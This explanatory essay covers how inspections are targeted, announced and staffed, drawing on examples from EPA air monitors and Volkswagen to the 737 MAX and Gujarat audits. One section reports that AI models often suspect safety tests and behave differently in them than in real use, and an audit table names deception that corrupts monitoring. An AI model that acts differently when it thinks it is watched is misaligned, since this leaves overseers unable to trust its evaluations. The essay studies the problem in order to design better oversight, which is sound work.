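A low-risk label also goes out of date if managers leave or owners cut budgets and nobody reinspects the service. CQC planned to start a new kind of assessment in June 2026 for services that it had rated good in every category more than six years earlier and whose data showed no significant risk. A rating that old reflects the managers of that time more than the present ones, and the data may come from the same sort of indicators that failed to identify poor hospitals.

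### Keeping some visits random

These failures are hard to detect when an agency visits only the sites its score ranks as risky, which is the best argument for choosing some visits at random. Random visits show how common problems are across all sites, including those ranked as safe, and provide unbiased results for training a new model. The simulations of other ways to select tax returns depended on random audits.

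An agency with 100 visits a year might divide them as follows. The figures for harm prevented are invented, but they use Gujarat's three-to-one ratio between targeted and random visits.

| How the agency chooses | Visits | Injuries prevented per visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted harm | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Officials' judgement, including follow-up visits | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Complaints | 10 | 2 | 20 |
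| Random draw from all sites | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| All visits | 100 | | 260 |

Using the score to choose the 15 random sites as well would raise the total to 290 injuries prevented a year, so keeping those visits random means preventing 30 fewer, or about 10 percent. The true difference would be somewhat smaller, because the existing score-based visits already cover the highest-scoring sites and visits to the next 15 would prevent fewer injuries.

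If the score stops working, as CQC's did, and its 55 visits prevent no more injuries than random ones, the agency prevents 110 fewer injuries a year. If the random visits reveal that failure one year sooner, the injuries avoided offset more than three and a half years of the additional injuries that result from choosing those visits at random.

Random inspections provide a baseline for judging a risk score. If inspectors find serious problems on 60 percent of the visits chosen by score and 20 percent of the random ones, the score is useful. The score isn't useful if they find serious problems on 78 percent of both, even though 78 percent would look impressive by itself.

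Fifteen visits in one year give only a rough estimate of how common serious problems are. If inspectors find a serious problem on 3 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 48 percent. After four years at the same rate, with 12 problems in 60 visits, the range narrows to 11 to 32 percent. The agency should therefore pool several years of results before redesigning its score, and a very small inspectorate may have to share results with others.

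American evidence gives little support to another argument some people make for random visits, that they keep every firm alert. Workplaces just above the cut-off for OSHA's lists were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected over two years than those just below it. Among workplaces that OSHA did not pick, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries afterwards. However, OSHA told workplaces they were on a list only when an inspector arrived, so most had no reason to feel threatened. The result is therefore weak evidence about firms that know they might be inspected.

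The share of inspections an agency should choose at random depends on what it can learn without visiting. OSHA received injury figures from workplaces it never inspected, so it could test its predictions against them and keep the random share small. A tax authority seldom discovers hidden errors without an audit, so it needs a larger random share. When nearly every site has problems, targeting helps little, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that CQC might do better to inspect every trust in turn or choose at random.

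However large the share is, managers will be tempted to divert inspections from it to workplaces they already consider dangerous. After an accident at a factory that everyone knew was dangerous, they would find it hard to defend having sent an inspector to a quiet bakery. OSHA's arrangement offers some protection because the software chose the workplaces once the local office had decided how many it could visit.

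## Deciding how predictable an inspection should be

After choosing which sites to visit, an agency has to decide how much to tell their owners beforehand. It can publish the date, the checklist, both or neither. Advance notice gives managers time to fix problems, which is part of the point of inspecting. But if they fix only what the inspector will look at, the agency learns little about the rest of the site or the rest of the year. Notice can therefore improve behaviour while making it harder to measure, and most agencies want to do both in the same visit.

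### When it pays to announce the patrols

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used police patrols to work out when an authority should announce what it will check. Suppose 10 patrols cover 100 roads, the fine for speeding is 200, and a patrol catches everyone who speeds on its road. If drivers don't know where the patrols are, speeding on any road carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine, so the expected fine is 20. Two conditions follow:

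- secret patrols deter speeding on every road if fine × (patrols ÷ roads) is more than speeding is worth to the driver
- announced patrols deter it on their own roads if the fine alone is more than speeding is worth

Suppose police patrol 10 of 100 roads, and keeping the locations secret means drivers face an expected fine of 20 for speeding on any road. If speeding is worth 15 to each driver, secrecy deters everyone on all 100 roads, while announcing the locations would deter drivers only on the 10 patrolled roads. If speeding is worth 30, secrecy deters nobody, so announcing the locations is better because it deters speeding on those 10.

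The police could also choose something in between, announcing 60 roads and saying that all the patrols will be on 10 of them, without revealing which 10. The chance of a fine on a listed road is then one in six and the expected fine is about 33, which is enough to deter a driver who gains 30.

| Speeding is worth | Roads without speeding: patrols secret | The 10 roads announced | A list of 60 announced |
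|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real drivers differ in how much they gain, which helps the case for secrecy. If some gain 15 and the others 30, secrecy stops the first group everywhere, while naming the 10 roads stops both groups on a tenth of the network. Secrecy is therefore better than naming the 10 roads if more than a tenth of drivers gain 15. It is better than the list of 60 only if more than six in ten drivers gain 15.

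Lazear applied the same reasoning to school tests. He concluded that a school should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will cover, because these pupils may give up on a broad syllabus. More able pupils learn more when the school is less specific about what it will test.

A published checklist works like the announced roads. If a factory has 200 hazards and an inspector has time to check 20, publishing those 20 will get many of them fixed but give the manager little reason to fix the other 180. That may be the best result available where penalties are low and repairs are expensive. Where penalties are high enough, the agency would do better to publish all 200 and keep secret which 20 it will check that day. The agency doesn't have to choose if inspectors can check everything, as Australian nursing-home teams did with their 31 standards.

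The bottom row of the table matters when penalties are small. If skipping a precaution saves an AI developer $5 million, a single California fine of at most $1 million won't deter the developer even if discovery is certain, so it makes no difference whether the state announces its checks.

Lazear's model assumes that people know the odds and weigh them rationally. It also covers only deterrence, not what inspectors learn. If police announce which 10 roads they will patrol and find nobody speeding on them, they have learned nothing about the other 90, and their readings are a poor guide to the speed of traffic in general.

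### Air monitors that run one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came close to making that mistake with air monitoring. It uses readings from a national network of monitors to decide whether each county meets the limits on particle pollution. A county that fails faces stricter permits for its factories, and its state can lose federal road money. Many of the monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and a laboratory has to weigh. To save money, the EPA let many sites run only one day in six, and it posted the year's dates online in advance. According to the EPA's 1993 figures, a site on that schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for one that ran daily.

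Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, checked the monitors against a NASA satellite that passes over each day at about 10:30 a.m. and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle levels were 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Levels were similar across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when the monitors ran.

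Neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle, so an innocent explanation is hard to find. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to create the gap. It did not appear around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

The best evidence comes from monitors that closed, because the calendar still showed which days they would have run and Zou could keep comparing the same days. Across 490 closures, pollution was about 2.1 percent lower on scheduled days than on other days while the monitors worked. The gap vanished after they closed because pollution rose on the days they used to run, while the other days hardly changed. The published calendar had apparently worked like an announced patrol, making the air a little cleaner only on the one day in six when the monitors ran.

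The gap averaged only 1.6 percent, but it was widest where it could do the most harm. It exceeded 7 percent when a county's reading for the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, then the annual limit, and was undetectable when recent readings had been far below it. Suppose a county's air averages 15.5 on unmonitored days, 7 percent more than on monitored days. If this lasted all year, the monitor would record an average of 14.5 and the county would pass.

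Factories seem unlikely to have organised this on their own, since they seldom see last month's readings and would have to coordinate with one another. Local governments do see the readings, and they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. In records from 346 areas, they were about 10 percent more likely to start a warning on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring calendar influenced about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings can explain only part of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These manufacturers usually run at about 60 percent of capacity and can shift work between days much more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

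A later study, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), used newer data and got less clear results. It compared modelled pollution levels at 1,187 sites when the monitors were on and when they were off.

| Monitor runs | Extra pollution when off: Zou, 2001–2013 | Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
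| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant | About 9% |
| Every day | No detectable gap | About 4% |

The columns disagree in every row, partly because they measure different things. Zou sorted days by the monitoring calendar, but the Inspector General sorted them by whether the monitor was running, so its unmonitored days also include breakdowns and maintenance. This matters most for daily monitors, which have no scheduled days off for a factory to exploit. A local agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects high pollution, but a wildfire might also disable the equipment. Zou also estimated pollution from satellite readings alone, while the Inspector General used a model that combined them with weather data and ground measurements.

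Looking at sites one by one, the Inspector General found worse air during off periods at 151 of 423 intermittent monitors and 22 of 609 daily ones. At some other sites, the air was cleaner during off periods. Allowing for the gap would have moved 31 of the sites with worse air from meeting the current limit to breaching it. The Inspector General cautions that none of this shows malicious behaviour at any particular site. EPA officials replied that their own analyses did not support the findings, but they did not share those analyses.

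The evidence for deliberate timing therefore rests mainly on Zou's work, which is careful but covers only the years up to 2013. The Inspector General also gives good reason to think many monitors still miss the dirtier days, whatever the cause.

In December 2024 the EPA stopped publishing the calendar and limited access to monitoring agencies and their laboratories. That should help if factories were using the calendar, but it will help much less if local governments were responsible, because they still receive it. Anyone who learns one date can also work out later ones by counting every six days, unless the cycle changes. Random dates would be harder to anticipate, but Zou points out that they would complicate the technicians' rounds, and the local agency would have to know them anyway.

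Continuous monitors avoid this problem entirely. They now cost about $22,500 a year on average, compared with $41,000 for filter-based ones, so the original reason for intermittent sampling has weakened. Sites that sample intermittently fell from 58 percent of the network in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023.

### Visits with and without warning

*Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers and colleagues, 2017), one of the few randomised trials of whether surprise helps inspectors find more failures, found no clear evidence that it does. Of the 23 Danish public hospitals that agreed to take part, 12 had unannounced visits and 11 had announced ones. Surveyors from a single pool of nine checked 113 indicators at each hospital. The unannounced visits found failures 0.6 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, surprise could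 plausibly have raised the rate of failures found by at most about 1.3 percentage points.

This result suggests that surprise doesn't always help, though it may not apply far beyond hospital accreditation. Many of the indicators concerned how a hospital was organised and how it planned patients' care. Staff can't change those arrangements in the week before a visit, and may not need to if they have kept them up since the previous accreditation. The managers had also volunteered for the trial, so even those in the unannounced group knew an inspection was possible.

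An unannounced inspection also stops being a surprise once the inspectors arrive. American hospitals receive unannounced accreditation visits that last several days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during those visits with others admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03 percent of the patients admitted during a visit had died, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions during visits. In major teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93 percent during visits and 6.41 percent at other times.

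The most likely explanation is that staff took more care while somebody was watching, though the study can't show what they did differently. If so, even an unannounced inspector saw the hospital performing better than usual. Records collected without an inspection visit, such as infection rates or machine logs, don't have this weakness.

The value of surprise depends on how quickly a manager can correct a fault and how quickly it will return. Two days' notice is enough to clear a blocked fire exit or refit the guard on a saw, and either fault can return a day after the inspector leaves. A manager can't replace a corroded pressure vessel in two days, and an inspector who wants to examine one may need the plant's engineer, its maintenance records and a planned shutdown. American workplace law makes it a crime to give unauthorised warning of an inspection, punishable by up to six months in prison,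 but allows notice when an inspection requires special preparation.

### Volkswagen's half-hour test

Emissions tests for cars used to be even more predictable than an announced inspection. For an American certification test, the car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about half an hour and instruments sampled the exhaust. Regulators published the pattern so that two laboratories could get the same result and no manufacturer could complain that its car had faced a harder test than a rival's. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

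Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected laboratory test conditions and ran the emission controls fully during the test, then reduced them in ordinary driving. The official result was accurate for the half hour it covered but nearly useless for estimating what the cars emitted on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, discovered the gap between laboratory and road emissions while trying to confirm that American diesels were clean. It expected them to be, because American limits were stricter than Europe's. In 2013 engineers it had hired at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them through cities, up hills and along motorways. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, but both passed when tested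 on rollers at a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which suggested that road conditions did not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

Three cars were enough only because the gap was so large. If the Volkswagens had been 10 percent over the limit, the engineers could not have separated the excess from the effects of traffic and temperature. The finding also took time to have consequences. The engineers published it in May 2014, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its models for the next year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

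Later that month the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, but declined to say which ones. The European Union has required a road test for new models since September 2017, in addition to the laboratory test. The car carries portable instruments on a trip of 90 to 120 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. This test resembles the list of 60 roads, because the manufacturer knows the permitted range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles but can't build a car around one exact sequence of speeds.

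Less predictable tests are also less repeatable, and regulators have to allow for that. The EU at first let a diesel car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. By 2023 it had cut the allowance for new models to 1.1 times, or 88 milligrams. The early allowance was generous to manufacturers, but a car emitting ten times the laboratory limit would still have failed.

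### AI models that suspect a test

Developers and government institutes run safety tests on AI models before release, partly to predict how the models will behave in use. Recent models often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic looked for this suspicion in its Claude models using tools that read a model's internal activity. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was 32 to 36 percent.

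The comparison with Volkswagen is only partly apt. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect the test, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without any developer intending it. Volkswagen's cars also behaved better in the laboratory than outside it, a pattern that may not hold for models.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, written for OpenAI. They examined long tasks in which a model working as an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use.

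They then changed what the models were told about the test. Telling the models what the test measured made a large difference to their performance, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Telling them only that it was a test had no significant effect. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning it would heed in ordinary work.

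That is encouraging for these six models on this kind of task, but it doesn't make the tests reliable. A test that makes a model look more dangerous than it is can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing or hold back a sound product. The error could also go in the other direction for another model or hazard.

This is why cheema's main complaint, that Anthropic reported how often awareness mattered but not what it changed, seems fair. Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 test cases, and awareness of the test shaped its choices in 430 of them. The failure rate in the other 570 is about 1.8 percent if they include all 10 failures, and zero if they include none. The overall rate is 1 percent either way, so a regulator would want to know which is closer to the truth. Even with that information, the cases in which a model suspects nothing may differ from the rest in other ways.

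One way to narrow the gap is to build tests from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed, and having the new model continue from the same openings. The developer then counts how often the new model does something undesirable. These tests cover what people actually asked for, including situations that a test writer might not have thought of. In a LessWrong post, OpenAI reports that the method has already exposed blind spots in older tests and informed release decisions.

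The method still depends on last month's conversations. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will ask it for things that those conversations don't contain. Sampling can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100,000. For rare and severe dangers, developers still need deliberately designed tests, even if a model may recognise them.

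Observing an AI system after release, like putting instruments in the car, comes closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know. It can show how far the rates predicted before release differ from the actual ones, and Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track this gap directly. But it reveals a failure only after a user has encountered it, which is too late to prevent the most serious harms. AI incident reports have the same limit.

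Observing an AI model in use also depends on the company's cooperation, whereas the engineers in West Virginia needed only three cars and some instruments. Outsiders can buy access to a released model and question it, but they can't see what it does for other users. As OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog, evidence from real use is less vulnerable to the effects of testing, but outside evaluators generally can't obtain it because the conversations are private. A regulator could require developers to compare test results with behaviour in use and report the difference for each model. The regulator would be relying on the developer's own account, though, unless someone else could check a sample of the conversations under strict privacy rules.

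## Choosing who does the checking

The people who know most about a firm's dangers usually work for it. A regulator can send its own inspectors, let each firm hire an auditor, assign the auditor itself, or authorise some of the firm's employees to check on its behalf. This choice affects how much the checkers know and whom they have reason not to upset.

| Who checks | What they know | Who pays them | How they tend to fail |
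|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | The law, and how other firms do the same work | Taxpayers, or firms through fees the agency sets | There are too few of them, they lack technical knowledge, or their managers overrule them |
| Auditors hired by the firm | The industry, and whatever the firm shows them | The firm, which can replace them | They report what keeps the client |
| Auditors assigned by the regulator | Much the same | A common fund, at a fixed rate | They skip the work if nobody checks it |
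| The firm's own staff, acting for the regulator | The most, including designs still in progress | The firm, which also controls their careers | They keep their concerns inside the firm |

### Auditors who need the client

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, which thought government inspections were failing, ordered highly polluting plants to have a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution in three seasons and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under seemingly strict safeguards, an audit firm could not stay with a plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for filing false reports.

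Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants were paying 24,000 on average.

Working with the board, the researchers tried a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

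- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed at 45,000.

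Towards the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that airborne particles were within the legal limit at 93 percent of these plants, including 73 percent where they were just below it (75 to 100 percent of the limit). The engineers found 59 percent of the plants over the limit and only 19 percent just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

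The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be due to better auditors signing up. Some distortion remained. Auditors in the new system put 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, while 14 percent of the engineers' readings fell there.

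Average pollution was also lower at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could easily have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the air result sound more certain than it is.

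The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the board's habit of saving its severe penalties for extreme polluters, who had the most to lose from an honest report. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, but the researchers think those readings were genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

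### What the experiment can and cannot credit

The design can show the combined effect of random assignment, central payment and re-measurement, but not how much each contributed. Every plant in the new system got all three, and 473 plants were too few to test them separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring still has a reason to invent readings. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can pocket the extra money. And if plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some re-measurement. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment didn't test it.

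Accuracy pay started a year later than the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, though other changes at those plants at the same time could also explain the jump. Re-measurement may help too, since audit firms that had recently had a reading re-measured became more accurate at plants still under the old system.

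Even if engineers re-measure only a fifth of readings, they have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of checking at least one of 10 readings that an auditor invented. A plant's pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little. The bonus therefore depended on an auditor's average error.

The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive". They also warn that two years may be too short to show whether the engineers would eventually collude with the auditors. Even so, the results look better than those of the same board's extra inspections during that period, which did not significantly reduce average pollution.

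In 2012 the board approved a reform based on the findings, and it took effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment in national rules, but left the audit fee to later guidelines. The fee deserves as much attention as the assignment, because if it is too low to pay for real measurements, a randomly assigned auditor may make up the results as hired auditors did.

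### The case for using the firm's own staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let approved employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. The main argument for this is practical. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told a Senate hearing that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

Lack of knowledge may be an even bigger obstacle than lack of money. The engineers designing a new flight-control system understand it best, and an official who joins late has to learn it from them. A company employee can also raise a problem while the design is still a drawing and cheap to change. Airline travel became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation. Many other things improved over the same period, but the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always reckless.

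Delegation requires somebody to watch the delegates. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf, or about one official for every 33 delegates.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

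Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. They blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA and didn't. Investigators also documented several cases in which Boeing's delegates failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to Business Jet Traveler. In 2016 one delegate raised concerns inside the company but never passed them to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately.

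This failure is to be expected when the firm under inspection employs the checker. The delegate had noticed something that an outside official might have missed, but the FAA never heard about it. However, the investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so using only government employees would not have solved the whole problem.

A report by one party's staff warrants some caution, especially where it assigns motives. But its most important point doesn't depend on motives. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations, and if they were right, compliance was a very poor indicator of safety for this aircraft.

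In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems like MCAS. It also gave the agency a say in which employees could act as delegates and created penalties for pressuring delegates.

### A missing set of bolts

Some delegates at Boeing helped decide whether a design was safe, while others inspected each finished aircraft and issued the airworthiness certificate it needs before delivery. The FAA took back the second job for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

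On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit, called a door plug, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

The FAA, not Boeing, was responsible for the final check on this aircraft. By then interior trim covered the panel, so no inspector, from the FAA or Boeing, could have seen the missing bolts. Making the checker more independent doesn't help if the check comes too late to reveal the fault.

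The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and at Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, or 37 percent, with 97 alleged violations, according to the Oman Observer's *FAA Audit of 737 Max production found dozens of issues*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Spirit failed 7 of 13. Each audit examined part of the production process, so the results don't mean that 37 percent of aircraft were unsafe.

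The violations concerned control of the manufacturing process, the handling and storage of parts, and control of the product, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Michael Whitaker, then head of the agency, said that they went beyond "paperwork issues" to the management of tools and the order of work, Axios reported in *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024).

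The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained documents in which the FAA listed 23 examples of employees who did not follow procedures or lacked the skill to do the work. In a Boeing survey that May, only 47 percent of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. Delegates work in the same company and could easily feel the same pressure.

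### What the FAA has handed back

After the door-plug failure, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It has since raised the limit in steps, to 47 in the summer of 2026. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all its new MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, Associated Press). The decision followed an eight-month review of production and quality systems, according to Walsh (2026) in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

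The FAA's main evidence was that its inspectors and Boeing's had reached similar findings. Comparing them was sensible, and more than most regulators do before they delegate. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had a strong reason to be careful while it lasted. Both groups were also checking finished aircraft, where neither could have seen that bolts were missing behind the trim.

Bryan Bedford, the current head of the FAA, made the better argument that government inspectors could now spend more time finding defects earlier in production. That would directly address the door-plug failure, provided the inspectors do move to the factory floor. The agency could also follow Gujarat's example and re-inspect a random sample of the aircraft Boeing passes. At 47 MAXs a month, checking one in twenty would mean re-inspecting two or three.

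On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the longest version. The approval also triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). These include an additional source of the measurement that wrongly activated MCAS, so that the aircraft depends less on any one sensor.

### Four levels of assurance for AI

AI regulators also lack staff and knowledge. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the most advanced AI systems. They propose building up a profession of private auditors, who would use confidential information to examine a company's safety claims.

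They want auditors to look at the whole company, because an audit of a public chatbot can be accurate and still miss a more dangerous model that staff use internally. An audit can also go out of date in days if the company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Since no single audit can cover everything, they define four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

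| Level | Length and rough cost | Access the auditor needs | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed models |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
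| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; safety-related messages; any relevant employee | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; short-notice visits; several independent audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

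Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought both might become feasible during 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

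The levels discourage a company from presenting a three-week test as proof that it is safe. At level 1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the test. An auditor reaches level 2 by reproducing some of the company's own evaluations and checking that the model under audit is the one customers get.

However, auditors with access can still be dishonest. Gujarat's auditors could have measured the pollution at every plant they visited, but many reported false readings because the plants were paying them. A level 2 audit by a firm that badly needs the next contract could be less trustworthy than a level 1 audit by a firm that would lose nothing by reporting problems.

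Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, require waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and make auditors disclose financial ties. They would also prohibit fees that depend on the findings. They admit that these rules aren't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access.

The small number of frontier developers makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's income. If all clients paid the same fee, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15 percent and eleven to stay below 10. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, which would be practical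 but would let auditors depend more on each client. An auditor could also take work from other kinds of clients.

For level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. For the lower levels, they list options, including insurers, a pool run by the regulator and an industry levy, but recommend only further research, with progress by the end of 2026. That seems too cautious for levels 1 and 2, the only ones companies can use now. The evidence from Gujarat comes from a very different industry, but it is a field experiment, and it favours a common pool. Several contributors work for organisations that conduct evaluations, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties well, but their employers could gain or lose from the choice of payment system.

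Random assignment would need some changes, because learning how an AI developer works may take months, while measuring a factory's waste water takes a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where getting to know a client is expensive. Re-measurement could be easier than in Gujarat, because a second team can rerun a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. Interviews and judgements about a company's safety culture would be much harder to repeat.

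### Inspectors who stay on site

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require outside testing of frontier AI, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a laboratory could notice an internal model or a relaxed safeguard between formal audits. How well this worked would depend heavily on whether they answered to the government or to the company.

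Nuclear power offers a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The inspectors walk around the plant, read its logs and attend its meetings. Plant operators pay much of the cost through fees, but the NRC employs the inspectors and decides where they work, so an operator can't replace one it dislikes.

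Residents may come to view the plant as its staff do, because they see the same engineers every day and rely on them for explanations. If a pump has leaked for three years without causing trouble, a resident who has heard the explanation twenty times may stop asking about it. This can happen without any bribe or promise of a job. To limit this risk, the NRC has capped postings at seven years and sent supervisors to check that residents remain objective.

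The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors while leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Workers discovered the hole in March 2002, when only a thin steel lining remained. Filters inside the building had been clogging with rust for years, but neither the plant's staff nor the NRC connected this to the lid. The case shows that inspectors can be on site for years and still miss a severe hazard. It doesn't prove that the residents had become too close to the company, because insulation hid the damage and they had many other things to inspect.

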